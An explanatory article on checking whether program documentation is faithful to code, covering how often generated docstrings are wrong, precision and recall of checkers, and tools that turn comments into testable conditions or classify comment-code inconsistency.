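# Checking that generated documentation is faithful to what a program does

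## What makes documentation faithful, and how often it is not

Software documentation explains what a program does and how to use it. It ranges from manuals and tutorials to short notes inside the source code. Much of it describes functions, which are named pieces of a program that take inputs and return a result. The description attached to a function is its docstring. Python programmers put docstrings between triple quotation marks at the top of a function. Java programmers write similar descriptions in comments called Javadoc, and "docstring" here includes those too. A docstring lets people understand a function without reading its code, so those who trust a false one won't see the lines that would reveal the mistake.

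Language models now write much of this text, and some of it is wrong. *Context Matters* (2026), a paper on generating such text, warns that a generated docstring can be plausible and still misstate what a parameter means, which errors a function raises or what else the function changes as it runs. It recommends that a developer review every draft. But when Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026), in *DocPrism*, reviewed suspected disagreements between real functions and their documentation, each function took a person between 5 and 15 minutes. Because review is this slow, people build checkers, which are automatic methods that judge whether documentation and program agree.

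Programmers use automatic tests to catch mistakes in code. A test runs a function on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. Programmers call the source of the right answer the oracle. It may be a value that a person worked out by hand, the output of an older version of the program, or a general rule, such as that sorting a list must not change its length. Documentation often serves as the oracle for checking code, because it records what the function is supposed to do. But when the documentation itself is being checked, the running program serves as the oracle.

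### A docstring with two false sentences

The following Python function cuts a list into pieces.

```python
def chunk(items, size):
    """Splits items into consecutive lists of exactly size elements.
    Joining the lists gives back items.
    Raises ValueError if size is not positive.
    Used to batch API requests.

    >>> chunk([1, 2, 3, 4], 2)
    [[1, 2], [3, 4]]
    """
    return [items[i:i+size] for i in range(0, len(items), size)]
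```

The last line splits the items. For five items and a size of 2, `range` produces 0, 2 and 4, and the function takes a slice of up to two elements starting at each of those positions. This gives `[[1, 2], [3, 4], [5]]`.

So "exactly size elements" is false, since the last list has one element. The sentence is true only when the size divides the number of items evenly, as in the printed example, where four items are split into two pairs. Running that example produces the printed output, so it does not reveal that the sentence above it is false.

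"Joining the lists gives back items" is true for every positive size, because each slice begins where the previous one ended. It is false for negative sizes, but the docstring's next sentence excludes those, and a fair reader would read the two sentences together.

The sentence "Raises ValueError if size is not positive" is only partly correct. A size of 0 does raise ValueError, Python's standard error for an argument of the right type but an unacceptable value. `chunk` doesn't check the size itself; the error comes from Python's built-in `range`, which doesn't accept a step of zero. With a size of −1, `range` produces no positions, so the function returns an empty list without an error. A tester who tried only 0 would judge the sentence true.

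"Used to batch API requests" describes a purpose. Presumably another part of the program sends requests to a web service in groups. Running `chunk` can't show whether this is true, because its output is the same whatever the caller does with the pieces. Sentences like this are common in generated text. In *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) had annotators review 300 summaries that three models wrote for real Python and Java functions. Of the problems the annotators marked, 35% were wrong accounts of what the code does, and 33% were irrelevant or concerned a purpose or usage that nobody could verify from the code. Wrong types made up 15% and wrong names 14%.

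### Kinds of mismatch

A claim is one statement in a document that can be true or false by itself. Documentation is faithful when every claim it makes about behaviour is true of the program as it runs. The `chunk` docstring is therefore unfaithful, and would still be if someone fixed only one of its two false sentences. The remark about API requests does not affect whether the docstring is faithful, because it is not a claim about the function's behaviour.

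Xu and colleagues sort disagreements by what is present in the text and in the code. In a direct mismatch, the text describes one behaviour and the code has another, as with "exactly size elements" and the short last list. In an over-promise, the text describes behaviour that the code does not implement. Xu and colleagues found one in pandas, a Python library for data analysis. According to its docstring, a function stores a record of every successful use of a calculation engine, but it only sets a flag and empties a list. The ValueError sentence in `chunk` is an over-promise for negative sizes, because nobody wrote the check. It could also be called a direct mismatch, because the text describes an error and the code returns an empty list. The border between the two categories is not sharp, but this matters little because the text is false either way.

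An omission occurs when the code does something that the text leaves out, though every sentence in the text may be true. Xu and colleagues call this an "under-promise". For example, the `chunk` docstring leaves out the TypeError that the function raises when Python cannot measure the input's length in advance, as with an open file that yields one line at a time.

Documentation is sound if nothing in it is false and complete if nothing is missing from it. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) gives an example that is sound but incomplete. The function `soft_br`, from a library that turns web pages into plain text, has only the docstring "Soft breaks". This does not contradict the code, but it does not mention that the function calls another function that alters stored settings, or that it changes a variable that affects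 how later line breaks are formatted.

Documentation is faithful, in the sense used here, if its claims about the program's behaviour are true, so a docstring with almost no content can easily be faithful. Completeness is harder to define. Eghbali and colleagues set the demanding standard that the text must contain enough information for someone to reimplement the function. Most documentation is deliberately less detailed. Xu and colleagues describe a function in Tesseract, a text-recognition program, that moves to the start of a list before fetching an element. The documentation omits this step, and they argue that callers don't need to know it. A false claim about behaviour is a defect for every reader, but whether an omission is a defect depends on who is reading and why.

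A mismatch between text and code also doesn't show which one is wrong. Xu and colleagues give an example from Hoppscotch, an open-source TypeScript project. According to the comment on one function, it returns the highest order index plus one, but the code returns the index itself. The programmer may have forgotten to add one, or the comment may have been wrong from the start, and nobody can tell which without detailed knowledge of the project. The same is true of `chunk`. If its author wanted negative sizes to raise an error, the code has a serious bug, because a program that mistakenly passes a size of −1 will send no requests and report no problem. If "exactly" was just careless wording, the text needs correcting. Deciding which to fix requires knowing what the author intended.

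Documentation can therefore be faithful to a faulty program. For example, `chunk` returns an empty list if `size` is negative. Saying so in the docstring would make it more faithful, but might also turn a bug into official behaviour.

### How often the text is wrong

Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) made an early, careful count in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*. They took 180 public methods (the Java word for functions) from open-source projects and had three models write a comment for each. One author read all 540 comments against the code, the other methods it called and the original human comment. A comment counted as inaccurate if any statement in it was false. A second author labelled a subset independently, and after discussion 87% of the first author's labels for that subset stood. At least half of the comments from StarCoder, an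 open-source model, contained an error, as did a third of those from GPT-3 and about a fifth of those from GPT-4.

These models are now old, and the test conditions were difficult. Each model saw only the method itself, without the surrounding code. Kang and colleagues also chose methods with long human comments, which probably gave the models more to get wrong. They counted false statements about the developer's intent as well as about behaviour, which is a broader criterion than faithfulness as defined above.

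Kang and colleagues' classification of GPT-3's errors has held up better than the rates they reported. Some comments hallucinated intent. One implied that a method accepted every compression format on a list, while the human comment limited it to four of them, a restriction that did not appear in the code the researchers examined. Other comments hallucinated a reference, such as a method called `addOption` that did not exist in the relevant classes. A third type came from a lack of code context. Without having seen a returned object's definition, the model wrongly said that the object contained start and end locations. In the fourth type, code mischaracterization, the model was given the relevant lines but described them incorrectly. One such method returns NaN ("not a number") when a parameter is non-positive, but the generated comment said it throws an exception. The ValueError sentence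 in `chunk` is the same kind of mistake. Lack of context and mischaracterization were the two more common types, and running the code can often expose both, which led the researchers to try generating tests from the comments.

Human developers also write unfaithful documentation. Xu and colleagues sampled 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular, actively maintained projects in Python, TypeScript, C++ and Java. Their tool, which uses a language model to compare text with code, flagged 337 of the functions. They read every flagged case and confirmed a direct mismatch or an over-promise in 211, or 11% of the whole sample. This is a lower bound, because they did not read the functions that the tool passed. Comparing this 11% with GPT-4's fifth does not show that people were twice as accurate, because the two figures come from different languages and different ways of choosing functions and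 finding errors.

Published rates of unfaithful documentation for models from 2025 and 2026 range from under 2% to nearly 60%. Much of that spread is probably due to differences in what the researchers counted.

Error rates are low when statements are judged one at a time. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined what coding agents told a developer while building one codebase. Of the 2,461 responses in which Anthropic's Claude stated a checkable fact, 5.7% were inaccurate. An AI system judged the accuracy, and it agreed with human verdicts on 98.2% of such facts. *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026) found a similar rate when a model read existing programs and listed requirements that they met. Of the 114 requirements the model marked as implemented, 7 (6.1%) were not. Six of these came from a student project and one from Mattermost, a mature messaging platform, but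 seven cases are too few to explain the difference.

One false claim makes a docstring unfaithful, so a writer that gets most claims right can still produce many unfaithful docstrings. If each claim independently has a 5.7% chance of being wrong, the error rate among Claude's checkable facts, then a docstring with four claims has a 0.943⁴, or about 79%, chance of being entirely true, and about 21% of such docstrings contain an error. In practice that share would be somewhat lower than 21%, because a model that misreads a function tends to get several things about it wrong at once. Longer documentation is more likely to contain an error because it usually makes more claims, and in *Context Matters* the generated summaries were about six times as long as the human-written ones they replaced.

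Rates are indeed higher when whole texts are counted. In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) found hallucinations in 14% to 22% of generated commit messages, the short notes that record each change to a program, depending on the model. The range was 43% to 47% for code review comments, which require the model to find a fault rather than just describe a change. The researchers used three small models that they had trained further for the task. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) put 15 questions about code to each of a range of assistants, including some leading models of 2025, and found hallucinations in 58.3% of the answers on average.

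How often a summary is wrong depends on the code as well as the model. Wan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLM-based Code Summarization*, measured a hallucination rate of 17% for summaries by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. When they changed the meaning of the code in ways designed to cause mistakes, the rate rose to 97%. Plausibly, the model was describing what similar-looking code usually does. If so, the 17% rate makes the model look better at understanding code than it is, and it will get wrong the functions that most need documentation because they do something unexpected.

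The lowest figure comes from the largest sample. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) studied 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed changes submitted for review, each with a description by the coding agent that wrote it. They judged 1.7% of the descriptions badly mismatched, ranging from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Their score combined three rough signals: whether the length of the description suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. The score did not test whether any sentence was true, so a description with one false sentence about behaviour would normally pass. When annotators sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand, the most common fault, at 45.4%, was describing a change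 that the agent never made. Another 22.0% were omissions that understated the scope of the change.

Developers' complaints reveal little about how often documentation is unfaithful. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) collected faults that developers attributed to AI-generated code, using repository histories, shared conversations with AI tools and interviews. Only 3.6% concerned documentation, compared with 24.8% for errors that stop a program from building or that show up before it runs. We would expect a low share even if false comments were common, because a false comment does not break anything when it is added.

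None of these studies measured docstrings written by the strongest models of late 2026. For docstrings that make a few claims, the evidence is consistent with an error rate between a few percent and 20%, and near or above 20% for unusual code.

### Measuring a checker

That rate affects how useful a checker can be. A checker can miss unfaithful documentation or flag faithful documentation. Recall is the share of unfaithful documents that it flags. Specificity is the share of faithful documents that it leaves alone. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are unfaithful, which is what a developer working through the alarms will notice. The base rate is the share of all documents that are unfaithful.

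Take a checker with 80% recall and 90% specificity, and give it 1,000 documents of which half are wrong. It flags 400 of the 500 wrong ones and, by mistake, 50 of the 500 good ones. Precision is 400 out of 450, or 89%. Now suppose only a tenth are wrong. The same checker flags 80 of the 100 wrong documents and 90 of the 900 good ones, so precision is 80 out of 170, or 47%. More than half of its alarms are now false, though nothing about the checker has changed. In general,

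precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

At a base rate of 2% the formula gives 14%, or roughly six false alarms for every seven.

A precision figure means little without the base rate of errors, and that rate is often artificial in test collections. Bae and colleagues had ChatGPT put at least one false sentence into every summary in their benchmark, because ordinary summaries did not contain enough errors for a rigorous test.

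Recall is harder to measure than precision because somebody has to read the documents that the checker passed. Xu and colleagues could compute precision on their main sample, where 211 of 337 flagged cases were confirmed (63%), but not recall. They did label a separate set of 52 Python functions in full, and the tool's recall there was 71%. If recall was the same on the main sample, it would contain about 297 real cases rather than the 211 confirmed, and the share of developer-documented functions with an error would be about 15% rather than 11%. Fifty-two functions from two projects are too few to give a reliable size for this correction, but it must be upward.

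The same correction applies to the pull requests. On 600 descriptions that Gong and colleagues labelled by hand, their score had a precision of 74% and a recall of 55%. If those rates hold for the full collection, about 300 of the 406 flagged descriptions would be truly mismatched, and the score would have missed almost as many. The share of mismatched descriptions would then be around 2.4% instead of 1.7%. This estimate is rough because they chose the 600 to cover the whole range of scores instead of picking them at random.

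## Breaking a document into claims that can be checked

Checking a docstring begins with splitting it into claims. A sentence is too large a unit because it often contains several claims, and only some of them may be false. The first sentence of the `chunk` docstring contains three: the pieces are lists, they follow one another in the original order, and each has exactly `size` elements. For a list of five items and a size of 2, only the last claim is false, so the author needs to change only that part of the sentence.

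Each claim has to keep any condition the original sentence placed on it. "If size is zero, logs a warning and returns an empty list" contains two claims, one about the warning and one about the returned value, and both apply only when the size is zero. Splitting the sentence at "and" without repeating the condition turns the second into a claim that the function always returns an empty list.

The next step is to sort the claims. Some describe behaviour, meaning what the program does for given inputs, and can be tested by running it. Others refer to code by name, and a tool can look the name up. Statements of purpose, such as "Used to batch API requests", have to be set aside because nothing in the function itself can confirm or refute them. A sentence can belong to two groups. For example, "Raises ValueError if size is not positive" names an exception and describes when it occurs.

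Each behavioural claim then becomes a condition and a result, a form that some test generators also ask models to produce. Programmers call a condition on the inputs a precondition, and a statement about the outcome a postcondition. The ValueError sentence becomes "if `size <= 0`, the call raises ValueError". The claims about length and joining can become code:

```python
# precondition: size > 0
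result = chunk(items, size)
assert all(len(piece) == size for piece in result)      # exactly size elements
assert [x for piece in result for x in piece] == items  # joining gives back items
```

Python's `assert` raises an error if the expression after it is false. With five items and a size of 2, the first assertion fails and the second passes, which is correct in both cases.

The precondition `size > 0` comes from the sentence about ValueError, not from either of the sentences that these assertions translate. Without it, a checker might try a size of −1, for which `chunk` returns an empty list. The false claim about length would then pass, because there are no pieces to have the wrong length, and the true claim about joining would fail, because joining no pieces doesn't give back the items.

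Adding a precondition the author never meant is just as harmful. A translator might suppose from the printed example that `size` must divide the number of items. The claim "exactly size elements" is then true for every permitted input, so the check misses the error.

### Rules for a few kinds of sentence

Before language models could do this translation well, researchers wrote tools that each handled one narrow subject. *iComment* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2007) covered comments about locks and function calls in Linux and three other large programs. A lock keeps two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. The comment "Caller must hold instance lock!" means that other programmers must acquire the lock before they call the function below it.

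iComment first cuts comments into sentences. A full stop is not enough to mark the end of one, since names in code such as `Struct_A.Size` contain full stops, so the tool also looks for a space. For locks, it keeps sentences that contain "lock" and at least one of ten words that often occur with it, such as "hold" or "acquire". A classifier, trained on comments that the researchers had labelled by hand, then matches each sentence to one of 12 templates. One template requires a program to claim a given lock before entering a given function, and another forbids it. The tool takes the name of the lock from the object of the verb, and usually takes the name of the function from the code just below the comment. Finally it follows the possible paths through the program and reports any that break the rule.

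This produced 1,832 rules. On held-out labelled comments, the translation was between 90.8% and 100% accurate, but those comments had already passed the keyword filter. The rules led to 98 reports, of which 60 (61%) were real disagreements. Some false alarms came from wrong rules and others from the code analysis, which could not always determine which lock a pointer referred to.

Tan and colleagues also had a way to guess whether the code or the comment was wrong. If, say, 80% of the relevant places in the code obeyed a rule, their tool treated the exceptions as bugs. Otherwise, it flagged the comment as possibly wrong. This works for a rule that many callers must follow, but not for a docstring about what one function returns, because there is only one implementation to compare it with.

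iComment could not handle conditional rules, and it skipped comments that merely explained code. The researchers expected such explanations to agree with the code beside them. That may have been reasonable for comments by the people who wrote the code, but generated docstrings consist largely of explanation, and models do misdescribe code that is in front of them.

In 2012, Tan, Marinov and colleagues, in *@tComment*, turned to Java and to `null`, the value that stands for a missing object. Javadoc gives a tool some help, because authors put tags in front of certain sentences. `@param` introduces the description of a parameter, `@return` describes the result and `@throws` describes an exception. @tComment needs only three rules:

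- If a `@param` description contains "null" with a negative word such as "not" or "never" within three words of it, passing null should cause some exception. If there is no negative word nearby, the method should run normally.
- If a `@throws` description contains "null" and the name of a parameter, passing null for that parameter should cause the exception that the tag names.
- If a `@throws` description contains "or", as in "if the collection or array is null", the rule applies to each parameter separately.

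On samples from seven projects, these rules had an overall precision of at least 98% and a recall of at least 93% for every type of property. Developers describe null in very regular phrases, so simple rules were enough. The tool then called the methods with random inputs, many of them null, and reported 68 possible mismatches, of which only 29 were real (a precision of 43%).

So the translation was almost always right but still led to more false alarms than true ones, partly because few comments were wrong. In 11 of the 39 false alarms, the rules had mistranslated the method's own comment. For example, one parameter's description began "if non-null, used to permit documents to be collected", and @tComment treated "non" as a sign that null was forbidden. The other 28 involved properties that were missing for the method itself, or wrong or missing for another method called earlier in the same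 test. Alarms were real more often when the comment specified an exception and none occurred (22 of 30) than when the tool predicted a normal run and an exception occurred (4 of 34).

Even a correctly parsed phrase can have two meanings. "Must not be null" may mean that the method throws an exception when given null, or it may be a precondition, in which case the method can do anything when a caller breaks it. Tan and colleagues chose the first reading because they were testing libraries, whose methods can't rely on callers to pass valid arguments. Similarly, if the docstring for `chunk` had said "size must be positive" instead of specifying a ValueError, returning an empty list for −1 would contradict it only on the first reading.

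*Automatic generation of oracles for exceptional behaviors* (Goffi, Gorla and colleagues, 2016) presented Toradocu, a tool that went beyond comments about null values and turned Javadoc comments about exceptions into oracles. Test generators often treat an exception as a failure even when the documentation specifies it. Adding Toradocu to one such generator, EvoSuite, reduced its false alarms by 33%. A later tool, Jdoctor, turns `@param` descriptions into preconditions, `@return` descriptions into postconditions and `@throws` descriptions into conditions under which an exception must occur. It does this by matching the words against patterns and against names in the code.

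Molinelli, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Tratto*, measured Jdoctor while testing a tool of their own. They wrote out by hand the 389 conditions they could extract from 274 Java methods. Jdoctor's precision was 62% and its recall only 16%. Its patterns missed "the series index (zero based)", which implies that the index cannot be negative. It could translate "the parameter passed to this method is null" but not "if null is passed in". When the researchers reworded 55 descriptions into 220 new ones, Jdoctor translated 49 correctly, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, translated 208. The researchers counted partly right conditions as wrong, which is strict, but that can't explain the failures on reworded text.

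### Asking a model for the condition

A language model handles varied wording, but tends to produce conditions where the text implies none. On the 389 conditions, GPT-4o had a recall of 89% and a precision of 24%. One of its conditions was that a parameter is either null or not null, which is always true. Others were not valid Java. Tratto limits such errors by building a condition one symbol at a time. A small trained model chooses each symbol from those that Java's grammar and the surrounding code allow. Molinelli and colleagues measured 72% precision and 52% recall for Tratto.

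A condition can be correct and still be useless, so it needs two measures. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) defined both in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* They gave models the docstrings of 164 Python problems and asked for a postcondition in the form of an `assert` statement. They counted a postcondition as correct if a trusted solution satisfied it on every test input, with about 775 inputs per problem. To measure its strength they collected incorrect solutions and calculated

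completeness = (incorrect solutions that violate the postcondition on at least one test input) / (all incorrect solutions).

The statement `assert True` is always correct and has a completeness of zero.

There was a trade-off between the two measures. When the prompt asked GPT-4 to capture only one aspect of the function, 77% of its postconditions were correct, and the correct ones rejected 52% of the incorrect solutions on average. When the prompt asked for the whole behaviour, 63% were correct, and those rejected 85% on average. Type checks, such as requiring the result to be an integer, were the most common kind in a hand-labelled sample and among the weakest, with a completeness of 27%. Postconditions that required part of the result to equal another expression reached 89%. For `chunk`, checking that the result is a list would not detect the false word "exactly".

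Some docstrings can be translated correctly in more than one way. In one problem, the function removes every number that occurs more than once in a list, so `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` becomes `[1, 3, 4]`. The docstring could equally mean that one copy of the 2 should stay, and GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each reading.

This definition of "correct" suits a benchmark in which the text and the solution are known to agree, but not a check of documentation. If somebody generates conditions from a false sentence and keeps the ones that the program satisfies, they will discard the accurate translations and keep the mistaken ones. Showing the model the code is also risky, because the program will satisfy a condition copied from its code even if the docstring is wrong. Endres and colleagues found that showing the code made no significant difference to correctness but seemed to lead to more postconditions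 that simply reimplemented the solution.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a tool that translates a sentence about a Java method into a formal condition without assuming that the sentence is true. Monty has a model write several candidate conditions and discards any that don't compile. It then runs the method on generated inputs to see which candidates hold. Separately, a model describes each candidate in English, and a model compares that description with the original sentence clause by clause, looking for anything missing or added. Each comparison produces a score from −1 to 1. Monty averages eight scores for each candidate and drops those with an average of 0.6 or lower.

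Monty then keeps the best-scoring candidate that the program satisfies and the best-scoring one that it violates. If both exist, it finds an input on which they differ and prompts the programmer to choose the outcome the sentence meant. For example, people sometimes use "positive" loosely to include zero, and a question about zero shows which meaning was intended. In `chunk`, the ValueError sentence gets the same verdict on either reading, because a size of −1 raises no error.

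An open model called GPT-oss wrote the right condition at its first attempt for 85% of 416 sentences that were true of the code. When Monty returned an answer, it was right 93% of the time. On 66 sentences that the researchers had altered to be incorrect or misleading, the first attempt was right only 55% of the time. Monty's answers on these sentences were right 61% of the time, and 23% of the time with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder. Liu and colleagues think the models are biased towards conditions that look valid. A model may therefore silently correct a false sentence while translating it. Stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, got about 90% right at the first attempt, but that comparison used only true sentences, so it provides little evidence about whether they share the bias.

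### Errors in the translation

At these accuracy rates, translation errors can make about half of the alarms false, even if the tests make no mistakes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and that a translator is right for 93% of the true claims and 61% of the false ones. It will give about 67 true claims a wrong condition. If the program violates half of those conditions (the half is a guess), they cause about 33 false alarms. Correct translations of the false claims produce about 31 real alarms. Anyone who receives an alarm should therefore see the sentence, the condition and the failing input together, and should suspect the condition as well as the documentation.

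A checker can also test the condition against the sentence automatically. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) use one model to translate the condition into English without seeing the original sentence, and another to compare the two English texts. They suspected that a model shown both the sentence and the condition would overlook what is missing, because after reading "sort a list" it would expect the condition to describe sorting. Their example is a condition that requires only that the output be in increasing order, which a program that always returns an empty list satisfies.

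In one test, the sentence described removing the first element of an array, but the formal version removed the last one. The first model described the result as containing all elements except the last, and the second model flagged the contradiction with the sentence.

To measure how well this works, the researchers assembled 3,234 pairs of sentences and formal statements in four formal languages. The pairs most like documentation come from the test set of Clover, a system that checks code, contracts and docstrings against one another. They combine docstrings from short textbook programs with contracts in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The other pairs come from competition mathematics problems. Benchmarks like this usually create wrong examples by altering correct ones, so a judge can score well just by detecting edits. The researchers therefore also rewrote many correct statements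 without changing their meaning, for example by adding a double negation. These rewrites make up 1,029 of the 1,854 faithful pairs.

The score is the average of two rates, the share of faithful pairs that the judge accepts and the share of wrong pairs that it rejects. A single question to Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, depending on the formal language. Adding a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches to the question raised this to between 83.0% and 88.9%, and claimcheck reached between 87.9% and 93.1%. Claimcheck improved on the question with the list mostly by accepting more of the faithful pairs. On Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, it caught fewer wrong statements, 88.4% against 95.9%. When the researchers showed the sentence to the first model instead of hiding it, the share of wrong pairs that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

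The benefit depends heavily on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained up to 27 points over a single plain question. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored between 91.4% and 94.8% with a single plain question, and its score with the two-step method came within a point of its score with the list. That comparison used a version of claimcheck that also showed the judge the formal statement and had done worse in the main test, so the fully separated method might still help a strong judge a little.

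Translating back into English can also make checking less accurate. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison from the Mathesis project, which used DeepSeek-V3 for every step. Direct judgement had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.85, compared with 0.65 for translating back. Mathesis tested hand-labelled mistakes that models had made themselves, which are closer to what a documentation checker will encounter than deliberately damaged statements are. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why their results conflict, but with a strong judge, a direct question that includes the list takes less computation and seems about as good.

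### Checking that named code exists

References to code can be checked as written. A tool can collect the names in a document and look each one up: a parameter in the function's definition, a function or class in the project and its libraries, and a command-line option in the list of options the program accepts. This check requires the least work of any available, and it can run every time the code or the text changes. If somebody renames `size` to `length` in the definition of `chunk` but doesn't update the docstring, the lookup will show that the docstring refers to a parameter that no longer exists.

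Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, tested such lookups on generated Python code rather than prose. Between 8.1% and 40% of the models' answers used library features that did not exist. The researchers ran tools that inspect code without executing it, such as Pyright, which works out the type of each expression and checks whether that type has the feature. The tools' precision was at least 98%, meaning that they rarely flagged a real feature as invented. Their recall, the share of invented features they caught, ranged from 14% to 85%, depending on the model, the tool and the set of problems.

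In prose, a tool must also recognise which words are names from the code. In the `chunk` docstring, `items` is both a parameter and an ordinary English word. Code formatting, underscores, brackets and Javadoc tags all help, but many authors use none of them. The tool also has to search the right part of the code, because a method missing from one class may exist in another, and a search of the whole project would wrongly accept it. Some text mentions missing code on purpose, such as a manual explaining that a new version has removed an option.

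## Comparing text and code without running anything

Looking up names cannot reveal that "exactly size elements" is false, because finding that error requires working out what the code does with the last few items of a list. The simplest way to automate this is to give a model the code and the docstring and ask whether they agree. The program never runs, so the method also works for code that needs a database or a particular machine. It is also fairly quick. Xu and colleagues' checker, DocPrism, took about 22 seconds per function on a single graphics processor.

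These checkers can reach the wrong verdict because models sometimes misread code. Their published accuracy ranges from excellent to too low to be useful. Much of the difference comes from the examples researchers used to train and test them.

### Checks during and after a change

Programmers record each change to a project as a commit, and the commit's diff lists the lines removed and added. A just-in-time check happens before the programmer commits a change. It uses the old code, the new code and the existing comment to assess whether the change has made the comment false. A post hoc check uses only the current code and its accompanying text.

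A diff makes an outdated comment much easier to spot. *CCISOLVER* (Zhong, Huo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from spring-data-mongodb, a Java database library. A programmer changed a method to handle a `Document` instead of a `DBObject`, but the comment still mentioned a "raw DBObject result". The diff shows `DBObject` being removed from the code, which strongly suggests that the comment is out of date. A post hoc checker doesn't have this clue and must consider every claim.

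Just-in-time checking assumes that the comment was true before the change. *Larger Is Not Always Better* (Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen, 2025) lists this assumption among the threats to its results. The assumption may be reasonable for a comment that programmers have relied on for years, but not for a docstring that a model has just written. "Exactly size elements" was false from the start, so no later diff would reveal the error. Generated documentation therefore needs a post hoc check first, and just-in-time checks become useful once people start changing the code.

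### Training data from old comments and new code

Training a classifier requires thousands of comments labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their code. Labelling them by hand is slow, so in 2021 Panthaplackel and colleagues derived the labels from the histories of 1,518 open-source Java projects. They compared consecutive versions of a method and its comment. Where a developer had changed both, they paired the old comment with the new code and labelled the pair inconsistent, assuming that the developer had rewritten the comment because the new code made it false. Where only the code had changed, they labelled the comment and the new code consistent. This produced 40,688 examples, about half of them labelled inconsistent. Each example contains one part of a comment: the summary, a `@param` description or a `@return` description.

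Both assumptions can fail. Developers forget to update comments, so some comments labeled "consistent" are out of date. They also edit comments that were already true, so some labeled "inconsistent" are accurate. Xu and colleagues report that Panthaplackel's group checked a sample by hand and found wrong labels on 26% to 28% of the "inconsistent" examples and 8% to 12% of the "consistent" ones.

Zhong and colleagues later examined 600 of the "inconsistent" examples and judged 274 (46%) to be mislabeled. In 219 of these, the developer had only added or removed information, such as by deleting "with the primary key" from "Removes the account with the primary key from the database". In the others, the developer had corrected a typo, changed a capital letter or a minor word, or reworded the sentence. The two groups probably disagreed about old comments that were true but less complete than the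 new ones.

Even a correctly labelled "inconsistent" example is artificial. It pairs an old comment with new code, but the developers changed both together, so the pair never appeared in the project and may not resemble the mistakes that developers leave behind.

Wrong labels also change what a high score means. Suppose that half the examples are labelled "inconsistent" and half "consistent", and that 27% of the "inconsistent" labels and 10% of the "consistent" labels are wrong. A checker that always gave the true answer would agree with 73% of the "inconsistent" labels and 90% of the "consistent" ones, and its F1 score would be only about 80%.

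### Classifiers that scored above a perfect checker

Panthaplackel's group trained a neural network called Deep-JIT on the data. DocChecker, from 2023, builds on Deep-JIT. C4RLLaMA, from 2025, is a version of Meta's CodeLLaMA fine-tuned on the same data. It also rewrites the comments it flags.

CCISolver uses a small model, UniXcoder, to find comments that are inconsistent with the code, and a larger model to rewrite only the comments UniXcoder flags. This division made the whole process about 36% faster than the system Zhong and colleagues compared it with. Human judges accepted 65% of CCISolver's rewritten comments, 59% of C4RLLaMA's and 49% of Deep-JIT's.

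Zhong and colleagues also cleaned the training data. They removed duplicates, used rules to discard trivial edits, and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B vote on the harder cases. The cleaned set, CCIBench, has 22,360 examples.

Nguyen and colleagues built a classifier called CARL-CCI and compared it with three of the others on both sets, using just-in-time checks. The table gives the F1 scores.

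| Classifier | Underlying model | Original data | CCIBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-JIT | A network built for the task | 82.0% | 87.2% |
| C4RLLaMA | CodeLLaMA | 85.2% | 88.7% |
| CCISolver | UniXcoder | 86.2% | 89.5% |
| CARL-CCI | CodeT5+ | 90.9% | 93.4% |

On the original data, all four scored higher than the 80% that a perfect checker would get. If the hand-checked sample was typical, they must have matched some of the wrong labels. They had partly learned to predict when a developer would edit a comment, perhaps because big code changes often come with edits to the surrounding text. They had also learned something about real inconsistencies, since they scored between 87% and 94% on 300 examples whose labels people had validated.

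CARL-CCI marks each stretch of the diff as added, deleted, replaced or unchanged, and presents the old and new code separately. On CCIBench, this marking raised the F1 score from 89.5% to 93.1%. A training method that pushes the representations of mismatched code and comments apart added only 0.3 points. With about 110 million parameters, CARL-CCI beat three models of about 7 billion that Nguyen and colleagues had trained on the same examples. The best of those, Qwen2.5-Coder, scored 88.5%. But CARL-CCI's advantage comes from the diff, which isn't available for a newly generated docstring.

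Without the diff, the early classifiers did little better than guessing. In post hoc checks, Panthaplackel's models had a precision of 56% to 63%, on data where flagging examples at random would give about 50%. C4RLLaMA seemed to have solved the problem, with a precision of 89% and a recall of 87% when Xu and colleagues repeated its post hoc test on the old data.

### The best classifier on ordinary code

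Xu and colleagues then ran C4RLLaMA on 500 unmodified, documented Java functions from active projects, and it flagged all 500. When they gave it each summary, `@param` and `@return` description separately, as in its training data, it flagged 1,158 of 1,159.

To measure precision, two researchers read C4RLLaMA's output for 50 randomly chosen functions. They counted an alarm as correct if C4RLLaMA had rewritten at least one passage that was wrong, even if the new version was also wrong. Its precision was 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 14%. By the same measure, its precision was 83% on a sample of the old data, so the drop came from the change of data and not from stricter counting.

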